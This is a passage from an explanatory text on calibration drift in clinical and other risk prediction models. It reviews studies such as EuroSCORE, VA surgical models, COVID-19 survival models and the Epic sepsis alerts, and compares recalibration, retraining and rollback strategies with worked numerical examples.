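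A loss for monitoring calibration should again reflect the difference between outcome and forecast. The monitored model's own forecasts then cannot replace the missing outcomes, because the predicted difference would be zero for every case and the unlabelled data would add no information.

### What a random sample of outcomes adds

In the invented hospital's later year, only the outcomes had changed. The confusion matrix and EM would therefore still estimate a base rate of 18%, although the true rate was 10%, and the weights for covariate shift would all be 1. With outcomes for 100 randomly chosen patients, the test on total events would detect the fall in the base rate about two-thirds of the time, and with 200 outcomes about 94% of the time.

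The patients to be tested have to be chosen at random. Suppose all patients with the event come back for a test, but only half of the others do. Among patients with a correct forecast of 0.10, the event frequency in those tested would be 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45) ≈ 0.18, so the forecast would look much too low. Testing only the patients whom the model flagged gives no information about the events it missed.

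The hospital can still sample some patients more heavily than others if it knows each patient's probability of being sampled. A simple random sample of 200 would include only about 40 patients with a forecast of 0.50, and their event frequency would have a standard error of 7.2 points. If the hospital instead draws 100 patients from each forecast group, that standard error falls to 4.6 points, while the standard error for the low forecasts rises only from 1.7 to 2.2 points. To estimate the overall base rate, the hospital weights the 0.50 group by 0.2 and the low-forecast group by 0.8, their shares of all patients.

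## Records of clinical models followed over years

Hospitals usually learn within weeks whether a patient died or had to return, so researchers can take years of stored records, compute a model's forecast for every patient and see how its calibration changed. Such studies show how large real drift is and how fast it develops. They give much weaker evidence about its cause, because many things change in a hospital at once and nobody varies them separately.

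### EuroSCORE and the fall in deaths after heart surgery

*Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models* reports that the logistic EuroSCORE was built from data on 13,302 patients who had operations in eight European countries between September and December 1995. By 2011, its forecasts for Great Britain and Ireland were based on 16-year-old outcomes. Hickey and colleagues reported an observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) of 0.76 for the model in 2001, slightly above the 0.73 implied by the averages.

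The ratio roughly halved in ten years, a fall of about 7% a year. If it fell steadily, forecasts perfectly recalibrated in 2001 would have been about 7% too high after one year and about 40% too high after five.

The mix of operations changed along with the patients, and bypass operations without any other procedure fell from 67.5% to 51.2% of the total. The usual explanation for the lower risk of comparable patients is better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare. Van Calster and colleagues mention that these improvements may also have made surgeons more willing to operate. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* describes a 15-year national series in which the death rate among patients in their eighties halved, to 4.4%, although their average EuroSCORE stayed high. It suggests that patients may also have become fitter for their age. If so, part of the fall in risk came from a covariate shift in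 something the formula doesn't measure. Nobody can separate this from the effect of better surgery in the records, because both lower the risk of patients with the same recorded inputs and so look like a concept shift.

Hickey and colleagues point out that the error matters for audits as well as for individual patients. In 2011, an auditor who relied on EuroSCORE would have expected 7.6 deaths per 100 operations. A hospital with typical patients and twice the national death rate would have had 5.6, and would have seemed to be doing well.

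EuroSCORE II replaced the earlier formula in 2012 and remains one of the most widely used models in heart surgery. According to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, researchers have recently developed a EuroSCORE 3 to recalibrate forecasts for current patients.

### Seven models of kidney injury

EuroSCORE is a single formula, so its record cannot show whether another kind of model would have stayed calibrated for longer. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) compared seven kinds of model that forecast whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, while in hospital. They built all seven on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals and tested each on admissions from the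 following nine years.

The c-statistics stayed at roughly 0.75. All the models came to overpredict, but the overprediction grew over time in the regression models and stayed small in the neural network and the random forest, which averages many decision trees. These two models were also well calibrated over forecast ranges that covered more of the patients.

The rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. If a model's average forecast had stayed at 7.7%, its O:E would have fallen to 0.81, a decline of about 2% a year, much slower than EuroSCORE's. The O:E may actually have fallen faster, because patients also became older and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes, which could have raised the forecasts.

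Davis and colleagues linked the growing overprediction to the falling rate of injury, and the differences between methods to changes in the associations between inputs and injury, a form of concept shift. A companion study, *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018), applied seven methods to deaths within 30 days, starting from VA admissions in 2006. There, the differences between methods had more to do with the mix of patients. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) reports that changes in this mix affected three methods less than the others: the random forest, the neural network and a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

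The theory of covariate shift partly explains this. Forecasts that are right for each kind of patient stay right when the mix of patients changes, and flexible models can come closer to this by capturing interactions between inputs. But flexibility cannot be the whole explanation, because the penalised regression lacks it and did about as well as the random forest on mortality.

All these attributions are based on timing. With one value a year for nine years, any two quantities that steadily rise or fall will be strongly correlated, whether or not one affects the other. The finding that the methods drifted differently is more reliable, because all seven were applied to the same patients in the same years.

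### A calibration curve updated case by case

Davis and colleagues concluded from the kidney study that hospitals should respond to periods of rapid drift as well as updating models on a fixed schedule. Hospitals need a monitor to detect those periods. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020) built one in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*. It uses a calibration curve that is adjusted slightly after every outcome.

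In its simplest form, the curve is the logistic map used for recalibration, with a constant a and a slope b. Let g be the curve's current value at a patient's forecast. When the outcome (1 or 0) arrives, the method, called stochastic gradient descent, makes two small corrections:

new a = a + η × (outcome − g)

new b = b + η × (outcome − g) × logit(forecast)

The step size η controls how fast the curve moves. Suppose η is 0.01, the forecast is 0.30 and the curve starts on the diagonal. An event raises a by 0.007 and a non-event lowers it by 0.003. If the event happens 30% of the time, these steps cancel on average. If the frequency drops to 20%, a falls by about 0.001 per case at first. With b fixed at 1, the curve covers half the distance to its new position, on the logit scale, in about 400 cases. Larger steps would move the curve faster but make it fluctuate more when nothing has changed.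 The system uses a refinement called Adam, which adjusts the step for each coefficient.

For each new patient, the system measures the distance between the forecast and the curve. It passes these distances to ADWIN, which compares the older and newer parts of a window of adjustable length. This version of ADWIN is one-sided, so it raises an alarm when miscalibration grows but not when it shrinks. ADWIN's theoretical guarantee requires independent distances, but successive distances are not independent because they come from nearly the same curve. The permitted false-alarm rate is therefore best treated as a setting to tune by simulation.

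With each alarm, the system also supplies a set of recent cases for fitting the update. In the simulations, the system detected drift accurately, and these sets consisted mainly of cases from after the drift began. Older cases dilute the correction. If the event rate falls from 10% to 6% and half the cases date from before the fall, recalibration will bring the average forecast to 8% instead of 6%.

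### Eleven years of surgical records

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) applied the system to 1,739,666 operations on about a million VA patients. They trained random forests on data from 2013 to forecast death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They followed two versions of each model from 2014 to 2023, leaving one unchanged and updating the other after each alarm. For each update, they used a statistical test to choose the simplest adequate correction.

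| Outcome | Rate in 2013 | AUROC in 2013 | Recalibrations | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.1% | 0.877 | 2 | 2014, 2018 |
| Readmission | 9.3% | 0.760 | 6 | 2014 (twice), 2017, 2018, 2020 (twice) |
| Pneumonia | 2.3% | 0.851 | 4 | 2014, 2016, 2020 (twice) |

Eight of the 12 recalibrations came in 2014 or 2020, and none came after 2020. An annual schedule would have updated the models in many quiet years and might have been slow to respond in 2020, when the pandemic changed the rates of all three outcomes. Some of the 2014 corrections may have had little to do with drift, since the pneumonia model already had an O:E of 0.92 (95% interval 0.86 to 0.99) on test cases from 2013.

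The researchers measured calibration with the integrated calibration index (ICI), the average distance between the forecasts and a smoothed calibration curve. It resembles ECE but does not use bins. Without updates, calibration and accuracy deteriorated in all three models, most in the readmission model, where the event rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. With updates, calibration stayed stable for death and pneumonia, but accuracy did not recover. For readmission, both calibration and accuracy returned to their initial level or better.

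After recalibration, the readmission model's sensitivity ended up below its initial level. The researchers classified patients as high-risk if their forecast exceeded 8.8%, a threshold they chose in 2013 and kept. As the original model's forecasts became too high, more patients probably crossed this threshold, including more who would later return. Recalibration would have moved many of them back below it. A hospital that recalibrates a model may therefore also need to reconsider its threshold.

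The test was used to choose between keeping the model and three kinds of recalibration. Retraining was not an option, so the record does not show whether it would have restored the accuracy of the other two models.

Updates that helped overall had mixed effects on the gaps between groups. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients, and updating improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. In the readmission model, updating brought the gap in accuracy between women and men back to near its initial size.

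Calibration for pneumonia shows why a gap between men and women can be hard to interpret. In the original model, calibration deteriorated for men and stayed stable for women, which narrowed the gap. Updating the model improved calibration more for men than for women, which left a wider gap in later years than without updating. The original model therefore looks fairer if judged by the gap alone, even though its gap narrowed because calibration got worse for men.

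Men account for 91% of the operations, so an update fitted to everyone mostly reflects them. In an invented example, 900 men and 100 women each have a forecast of 4%. The men's risk has fallen to 3% and the women's is still 4%, so the overall rate is 3.1%. Recalibrating to 3.1% reduces the error for men from 1 percentage point to 0.1 but creates an error of 0.9 points for women.

Such effects are hard to measure even in a dataset of this size. Each quarter, the VA performed about 3,700 operations on women, fewer than 40 of whom died. Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They did not correct for the many comparisons they made, although they used a stricter significance level of 1%.

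### Survival forecasts during the pandemic

Calibration can also fail within months. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) describes three models of 28-day survival for COVID-19 patients at 12 hospitals of Northwell Health, a system in the New York area. The researchers developed the models on 7,346 patients from March and April 2020 and applied them to 25,677 patients admitted over the next two years. The share of patients who died within 28 days was 23.0% in the early group and 10.9% in the later one.

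Northwell's own model, NOCOS, had an ICI of 0.047 on early patients from a hospital left out of its development. Without updates, its ICI rose to 0.119 on the later patients, while its AUROC fell only from 0.772 to 0.758. This average error of about 12 percentage points is roughly equal to the fall in the death rate, so the model probably overestimated the risk of death for almost all patients. In that case, its O:E for deaths was about 0.48, and EuroSCORE took years to overestimate risk by that much.

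Levy and colleagues then tested automatic updating. After every 500 patients, the program calculated the ICI for the most recent 2,000 patients with known outcomes and updated the model if the ICI exceeded 0.03. With a death rate of 11%, an overall error of 3 percentage points is about four standard errors for 2,000 patients, so chance alone would rarely trigger an update. The table gives the ICI over the full two years under several updating policies.

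| Model | No updates | New constant | New constant and slope | Same inputs, new coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOCOS | 0.119 | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Logistic regression | 0.116 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.109 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

Changing only the constant removed most of the error, as expected if the main problem was a general overestimate. Without updates, XGBoost, a flexible model, was hardly better than the others. The advantage that flexible models had in the VA kidney study therefore did not appear here, where the fall in risk was much larger.

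Updating slightly lowered the AUROC of NOCOS, from 0.758 to 0.755. Logistic recalibration preserves the order of patients only among those who receive the same correction. The AUROC covers the whole two years, and different corrections can change the order of patients from different months.

The program waited 28 days for each patient's outcome. Levy and colleagues found that an earlier approach, which ignored this wait, made updating look better than it would be in practice. The hospitals admitted about 36 of these patients a day on average, so a window covered roughly eight weeks. Because of the wait, its most recent patient had arrived at least four weeks earlier. During a wave the window filled faster, but the four-week wait stayed the same.

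To judge whether the errors mattered for decisions, the researchers calculated net benefit. If doctors treat everyone whose risk exceeds a threshold t, then

net benefit = [patients treated who have the event − patients treated who do not × t / (1 − t)] / all patients.

Suppose doctors treat patients with a forecast above 0.30, and 100 patients have a forecast of 0.35 but a true risk of 0.17. Treating them adds 17 − 83 × 0.43 = −19 to the figure in brackets, which is worse than the 0 added by treating none of them. Without updates, all three models had a negative net benefit over a wide range of thresholds, so using them could have done harm. With updates, the net benefit was mostly positive.

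A loss of calibration does not always affect decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed six models at two German hospitals with about 370,000 cases in total. AUROC did not change significantly from year to year. The calibration curves shifted for delirium and sepsis but not for kidney injury. Net benefit at the relevant thresholds did not change significantly for any of the three conditions. Delirium and sepsis each affected only 1% to 2% of patients, so part of the apparent shift may be noise, and a moderate loss of net benefit would have been hard to detect.

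*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tests a sepsis model for intensive care, trained on data from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. With a threshold of 10%, among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and gave seven more false alarms than it had for patients from 2008 to 2010.

### The sepsis alerts paused in April 2020

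The best-known shutdown of a clinical model during the pandemic was that of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use. Piatek explains in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the model's score is the percentage chance that a patient will develop sepsis within six hours, and that the University of Michigan's hospital issues an alert at a score of 6.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) is the primary account of the rise in sepsis alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported receiving too many. The researchers later counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan. From three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case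 to three weeks after it, the daily total rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

Sepsis model alerts rose by a total of 43% across 24 hospitals. One institution paused its model because nurses complained, not because of that increase. Later papers sometimes merge these two facts. The VA surgical study, for example, describes one sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% and which its users then disabled.

The number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell by 35% over the same weeks, from 10,159 to 6,634, and the share with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Cancelled elective operations explain part of that rise. Even if none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, the earlier count of 953 alerts would have been 14% of the 6,634 patients. The other 410 alerts must have come from sicker patients, from scores that were too high for COVID-19 patients, or from both.

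Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so we cannot tell from their data which of these explanations is correct. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses the Michigan case as an example of a model that underperforms because its data have changed. That is plausible but unproven, since a perfectly calibrated model would also issue more alerts if more patients were at high risk. The model may have been inadequate whether or not the data changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an evaluation on 38,455 hospital stays in which the model had an AUROC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and gave about seven false alarms for every correct one.

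The pause was still reasonable because nurses could not respond to so many alerts, whether or not they were right. The number of alerts was also known every day, long before anyone could have measured calibration.

### When a useful forecast looks too high

All these records compare forecasts with outcomes that the forecasts may have influenced. A model that helps doctors prevent deaths will therefore seem to overpredict them, and the effect can be large.

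Suppose a model forecasts a 0.10 risk of death for each of 1,000 patients and a 0.40 risk for each of another 1,000, and both forecasts are right for patients who get no extra treatment. Doctors give extra treatment to everyone with a forecast above 0.30, which halves their risk. The first group then has 100 deaths, and the second has 200 instead of 400.

| Measure | Without treatment | With treatment |
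|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 500 | 300 |
| O:E | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Calibration slope | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| c-statistic | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The model seems to have deteriorated on every measure because its forecasts helped doctors save 200 lives. If the hospital recalibrates it, the forecast of 0.40 becomes 0.20, which is below the treatment threshold, so doctors stop treating these patients and 400 of them die. The next recalibration moves the forecast back to 0.40, and the cycle starts again. Jenkins and colleagues argue for shortening the delay between detecting drift and updating the model. That is sensible for ordinary drift, but here it would only speed up the cycle.

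The calibration curve shows errors only in forecasts above the threshold, so doctors' responses to the model may have caused them. But a new drug that doctors give to all high-risk patients, regardless of the model, would produce the same curve.

Feedback can also hide errors. Northwell's staff used NOCOS for triage and discharge and to guide decisions with palliative care teams. If a high predicted risk of death leads doctors to withhold intensive treatment, the lack of treatment can contribute to the patient's death and make a forecast that was too high look correct.

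A diagnostic model's forecast can change who gets tested, and therefore which cases enter the records, even though it cannot change whether the patient already has the disease. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* predicts that T-MACS, an algorithm for diagnosing heart problems in emergency departments, will lose performance partly because its use changes both the mix of patients and the associations between inputs and outcomes.

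The most direct remedy is the randomly chosen hold-out group mentioned earlier, whose doctors do not see the forecast. In the example, measuring the death rate at a forecast of 0.40 with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 96 such patients. Treatment would have halved their risk, so about 19 of them would die who would have lived with treatment. Few hospitals could justify this once they know the treatment works, but it is easier to defend while the benefit is uncertain.

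A hospital can instead record who received treatment and check the forecasts only on those who did not. Suppose doctors treat 800 of the 1,000 patients with a forecast of 0.40, and 80 of the other 200 die, which is 40%, as forecast. This check works only if the untreated patients resemble the treated ones. If doctors don't treat the patients who look healthiest, whose true risk is 0.25, only 50 of the 200 will die and the forecast will look too high again. Statistical adjustment can correct for recorded differences, but not for impressions that doctors didn't record.

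Another option is to compare patients just above the treatment threshold with those just below it. If the threshold is 0.30, patients with forecasts of 0.31 and 0.29 should have almost the same risk without treatment, so a sharp difference in their death rates is an estimate of the treatment's effect. The hospital can then estimate how many of the treated patients would have died without treatment. However, this method requires doctors to follow the threshold closely, and the treatment may work differently for patients with much higher forecasts.

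Feedback also limits what researchers can learn by replaying updates on old records, as the VA and Northwell studies did. The VA researchers built their models for the study, so their forecasts did not influence treatment, and the replay is a fair test of calibration. At Northwell, staff used the survival forecasts, and different forecasts might have led to different treatment and different outcomes. Neither replay can show whether updating would have saved lives, because the doctors had already made their decisions.

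## Comparisons of recalibrating, retraining and rolling back

Suppose a patient has a forecast of 0.15 and a true risk of 0.25. If doctors treat everyone with a forecast above 0.20, this patient wrongly goes without treatment. If they treat only patients with a forecast above 0.50, this patient would go untreated even with an accurate forecast.

The net benefit formula used for the COVID-19 survival models gives the size of the loss. At a threshold of 0.20, treating 100 such patients would add 25 − 75 × 0.25 = 6.25 to the figure in brackets, but that gain is lost because their low forecasts leave them untreated. The loss is smaller for errors close to the threshold. If the forecast is 0.19 and the true risk 0.21, treating 100 patients would add only 21 − 79 × 0.25 = 1.25.

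Drift can still lead to wrong decisions for some patients when the threshold is high. If all patients' true odds are 1.89 times their forecast odds, as for the patient above, then a forecast of 0.12 now means a risk of about 0.20, and a forecast of 0.35 means a risk of about 0.50. Decisions are therefore wrong for patients with forecasts between 0.12 and 0.20 if the threshold is 0.20, and between 0.35 and 0.50 if it is 0.50. A hospital can count its patients in the relevant range before deciding whether to act on the drift. Every error matters when people use the forecast itself, for example to set the interest rate on a loan.

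### Updates from the simplest to the most complex

| Response | What it can repair | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Nothing | Evidence that the error is tolerable |
| New intercept | Forecasts that are all too high or all too low | Forecasts and a few dozen events |
| New intercept and slope | Also forecasts that are too extreme or too cautious | Forecasts and preferably a few hundred events |
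| Flexible recalibration | Also errors that change direction along the curve | At least 200 events and 200 non-events |
| Retraining | Changed relationships between inputs and outcome | All the inputs, and many events per coefficient |
| Return to an earlier version | A faulty update | A stored version that still works |

These data requirements are rough. With 60 events among 456 patients, a new intercept has a standard error of about 0.14, or 1.6 percentage points at a risk of 13%.

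*Learning from drops*, a 2026 article on cancer prediction, recommends a similar order, starting with recalibration if the model still ranks patients well. Developers can also add new inputs, such as a treatment that did not exist before. Rolling back to an earlier version does not help when the world has changed, because that version is even older.

### Choosing the simplest adequate update

A more complex update nearly always fits the recent data better, even when it will do worse on future patients. Vergouwe (2017) proposed a series of likelihood-ratio tests to limit this problem. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* sets out the steps for outcomes with several categories. The procedure first compares the original model with a fully refitted one and keeps the original if the refitted model does not fit significantly better. Otherwise, it compares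 the refitted model with the original given a new intercept, then with the original given a new intercept and slope, and stops at the first update that fits about as well as the refitted model.

In Vergouwe's prostate cancer example, only the intercept was a real problem. It needed an adjustment of 2.58, which multiplies the odds by 13. A separate test of the refitted model against the original was significant, but the refitted model was overfitted, with a calibration slope of 0.86 in internal validation. The series of tests correctly selected the model with only the intercept updated.

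Likelihood-ratio tests suit regression models but not a random forest. They also judge each update on the same data that produced it. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, developed a test that works for any model that outputs probabilities. It considers five options: no change, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, a flexible recalibration curve and retraining. The test has three steps:

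1. Draw a random sample of the recent cases with replacement, fit every update to it, and apply the updates to the cases left out of the sample. Repeat this many times and pool the forecasts.
2. Resample the pooled forecasts to measure how much each option's Brier score varies by chance.
3. Choose the simplest option whose score is not significantly worse than the best one.

For the invented hospital's later year, fitting a new intercept lowers the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.080. Fitting the slope as well would lower it by only 0.00003 more, so the test should select the intercept-only update. With 1,000 patients, the improvement of 0.010 is almost four standard errors. With 100 patients, it is just over one standard error, and the test would probably leave the forecasts unchanged.

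Davis and colleagues found the test similarly conservative with small samples from VA hospitals, where it sometimes selected a simpler update than data from later patients supported. In their simulations, it usually selected a new intercept when the event rate changed and retraining when the relationships between inputs and outcome changed. The recalibrations of the surgical models described earlier were chosen with this test.

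*Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) compares a test for choosing model updates with two simple policies, never updating and retraining every year. The test mostly selected occasional recalibration, and its forecasts were better calibrated than those of either alternative. The right timing and extent of updates differed between regression, random forests and neural networks, so a schedule that suits one model may not suit another at the same hospital.

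### Update intervals for lung transplant patients

Developers update many models on a fixed schedule rather than in response to a test. Jenkins and colleagues report, for example, that QRISK is now updated every year. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) examined how often to update and how much old data to include, using a model of death within a year of a lung transplant in the United States. A related score, which helps to allocate donor lungs there, changed only twice between 2005 and 2015.

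The model was fitted to 2,853 patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died, and then updated on 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015, of whom 13.2% died. Each quarter of the later period had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. The first result column of the table shows updates every quarter and the second shows updates every eight quarters, both using only data since the last update. The third shows quarterly updates using the latest eight quarters of data. Each cell gives the Brier score and the calibration slope.

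| Strategy | Every quarter | Every 8 quarters | Every quarter, 8 quarters of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118, 0.79 | 0.118, 0.79 | 0.118, 0.79 |
| New intercept | 0.113, 0.76 | 0.114, 0.76 | 0.113, 0.80 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.113, 0.77 | 0.114, 0.80 | 0.113, 0.92 |
| Vergouwe's tests | 0.116, 0.12 | 0.114, 0.58 | 0.114, 0.64 |
| Retrain | 0.118, 0.02 | 0.114, 0.57 | 0.113, 0.76 |

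Retraining every quarter gave no better a Brier score than leaving the model unchanged, and it made the calibration slope much worse. The model has 15 coefficients, and each quarter had only about four deaths per coefficient. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had a large rise in creatinine, a marker of kidney function, so the data contained no information about the coefficient for such a rise. Retraining on eight quarters of data only matched recalibration on the Brier score.

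Vergouwe's tests did not prevent overfitting here. With one quarter's data per update, they selected retraining five times, and those few retrained models were probably enough to make the overall slope poor. With two quarters' data, the tests never selected retraining, and the slope was 0.75.

Refitting the intercept three times over six years gave almost the same Brier score as refitting it 24 times. This may be partly because the model ranks patients poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.60. Forecasting 13.2% for every patient would have given a Brier score of 0.115, better than the original model's and only slightly worse than the best one in the table. Most of the benefit of updating therefore came from correcting the average risk. A model that discriminates better might gain more from retraining.

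The design also makes frequent updates look better than they are. Schnellinger and colleagues updated the model with one quarter's one-year outcomes and tested it on the next quarter's patients. In practice, those outcomes would not have been known for another year.

### Simulations of survival models

In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) simulated models that forecast how long patients survive. These models calculate each patient's risk at a given moment by multiplying a baseline rate by a factor that depends on the inputs. Recalibrating the intercept means estimating a new baseline rate. The study also tested Bayesian updating, which combines the previous coefficients with the new data and gives the older estimates slightly less weight at each update.

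The simulations covered six scenarios with 600 datasets each. Each original model was developed on data from 10,000 patients, and quarterly updates followed for a year. When nothing changed, updating made calibration slightly worse because each update added noise. When the event rate rose or fell, every quarterly method kept calibration close to ideal, but without updates it steadily worsened. Updating once helped for a while, but regular updates did better overall.

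Recalibrating the baseline did not fully correct the model after a new treatment was introduced. With about 1,000 new patients a month, the calibration intercept of the model without updates fell to between −0.58 and −1.18. In these survival models, the intercept is the logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected events, so at −1.18 fewer than a third of the predicted events occurred. Recalibration brought the intercept to about −0.3, while retraining and Bayesian updating brought it within 0.02 of zero.

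Retraining failed when doctors also gave the treatment to patients with a less common second illness. Too few of these patients had events, so the program could refit the model in only 5% to 32% of the datasets and kept the previous version in the rest. Over the last three quarters, the calibration intercepts were −0.45, −0.85 and −0.76 for retraining and −0.29, −0.55 and −0.18 for recalibration. The intercepts for Bayesian updating again stayed close to zero because its earlier estimates made up for the lack of data.

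Its advantage was less clear in real data. Tanner and colleagues applied the methods to the risk of catching and dying from COVID-19, using records of a million people in the UK. The table gives the calibration intercepts when they tested each updated model on the following period.

| Test period | No update | New baseline | Retrained | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2020 | −2.12 | −0.79 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
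| November 2020 to January 2021 | 0.56 | 3.16 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| February to April 2021 | −0.49 | −0.66 | −1.10 | −1.12 |

The value of 3.16 means that about 24 times as many people died as the recalibrated model predicted. That model's baseline came from August to October, when few people were dying, but the next period included the winter wave. The retrained and Bayesian models used local infection rates as an input, which probably helped them then. In the last period, the model that had never been updated was the best calibrated. Updating relies on the next few months resembling the last few, which they often don't during an epidemic.

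The Bayesian method also performed poorly at first. After its first update, its c-index, the survival version of the c-statistic, was 0.76, compared with 0.92 for the original model. The two models made different assumptions about the baseline rate, so the earlier coefficients did not transfer well.

### Forecasting whether retraining will pay

An update can improve the forecasts and still cost more than it is worth. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, write the total cost over T periods as

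cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the model's error rates in the T periods,

where α is the price of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If α is 0.1 and retraining would lower the error rate by 3 percentage points in each of the next five periods, it saves 0.15 and is worth doing. If α is 0.9, it is not.

Nobody knows the future error rates, especially for a model that does not exist yet. The method forecasts them by linear regression on the date of the training data, the date of use, the gap between the two and some measures of input shift, and estimates the uncertainty of each forecast. The retraining rule then compares pessimistic estimates of the total cost with and without retraining, each set at the level the cost should stay below 95% of the time.

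On electricity price data with α = 0.9, the best possible schedule was never to retrain, which cost 2.68. The proposed method retrained in about one run in ten and cost 2.69, while retraining whenever ADWIN detected a change cost 3.27. With α = 0.1, the best schedule retrained 5.6 times on average and cost 1.93. The proposed method retrained 2.5 times and cost 2.24. Because ADWIN ignores the cost of retraining, it still retrained only once, and cost 2.47.

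Across a range of prices, the method was best on six of seven datasets. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.1293 against 0.1294 on a set of restaurant and hotel reviews. The experiments measured accuracy and did not include recalibration. The method works with any bounded loss, so a hospital could use the Brier score instead, but Regol and colleagues did not test that in these comparisons.

### Recalibrating or retraining a credit model

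In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared both kinds of update on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018, 20% of which ended in default. They trained a model of decision trees on loans from before 2010 to forecast whether each borrower would default, then tested it on nine yearly groups of loans.

The selective policy first measures how much this year's inputs differ from those of recent years. If the shift is small, it does nothing. If the shift is moderate, it recalibrates when ECE is above a limit. If the shift is large, it retrains the model, and also recalibrates it when ECE or AUROC is poor. Retraining costs 5 units and recalibration costs 1. "Volatility" in the table is the average absolute yearly change in AUROC plus the average absolute yearly change in ECE.

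| Policy | Mean AUROC | Mean ECE | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Selective policy | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The reported 73% saving comes from the reduction from 45 units to 12, and it depends on the assumed prices. One retraining and two recalibrations cost 7 units, so the total reaches 12 only if it includes 5 for the initial training. The study does not include initial training in the cost of never updating. If recalibration cost as much as retraining, because both needed the same approval, the saving would be 56%.

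The selective policy was also worse calibrated than yearly recalibration, which used fewer resources. Its main advantage was low volatility, but a model that is equally wrong every year also has low volatility. A version with one fewer recalibration had a mean ECE of 0.026 instead of 0.032, but Rahman and Tabassum preferred the one with the extra recalibration because its volatility was lower.

They also chose the policy's thresholds using the same nine years' results, so it might perform worse in later years. Its volatility was 0.029, against 0.031 for yearly retraining, and this difference is small compared with the uncertainty from only nine data points. A more basic weakness is that the policy acts only when the inputs shift, so it would not have corrected the invented hospital's forecasts.

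### Corrupted data and trial releases

Retraining can do harm when the apparent drift is a data fault. Suppose some laboratories start to report blood glucose in different units, which makes the numbers 18 times smaller. Glucose predicts risk poorly in the mixed data, so a model retrained on them gives it too little weight. Once someone repairs the fault, the original model will work again, but the retrained one will still underweight glucose.

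Faulty outcome data is just as dangerous. If a broken link between databases loses half of all recorded deaths, patients with a 0.20 risk of death appear to have a risk of 0.10. Recalibration then halves their forecasts, and doctors who only treat patients with forecasts above 0.15 stop treating them.

A trial release, which software engineers call a canary release, limits the damage from a bad update. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, the new model first handles one case in five until 300 of its cases have known outcomes. If it does clearly worse than the old model, the system cancels the trial and restores the old one. Otherwise, the new model handles all cases until another 600 outcomes are known, while the old model continues to make predictions in the background. To become permanent, the new model must also win enough of the cases that only one model gets right:

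z = (cases only the new model got right − cases only the old one got right) / √(total of both).

The new model stays if z is at least 1. With 50 wins and 38 losses, z is 1.28, so it stays. A new model that is no better than the old one would still pass this final check about 16% of the time.

This trial compares accuracy, so it could reject a sound recalibration like the one in the ovarian tumour example. A trial of a recalibrated model should instead compare Brier scores or net benefit. If the forecasts do not influence the outcomes, both models can also forecast every case in the background, which gives data faster than sending one case in five to the new model.

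A trial release does not protect against deaths missing from the records, because it scores both models against the same faulty records and the model fitted to those records will look better. Someone has to check a sample of outcomes against another source. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* describes a system with a separate check for faulty inputs, which looks for sudden changes in averages, missing values and readings that stop varying. If corruption persists during a trial, the system cancels the trial and blocks retraining until 200 cases in a row look normal or a time limit expires.

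### Retraining, alerting and rollback on 13 data streams

The same study tested a graduated policy that combines these safeguards. It retrains the model only if a detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the recent outcomes are known and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If there are signs of trouble but not all three conditions are met, it alerts a person. The researchers compared it with six other policies on eight real data streams and five with artificial changes. They had predicted it would do best overall.

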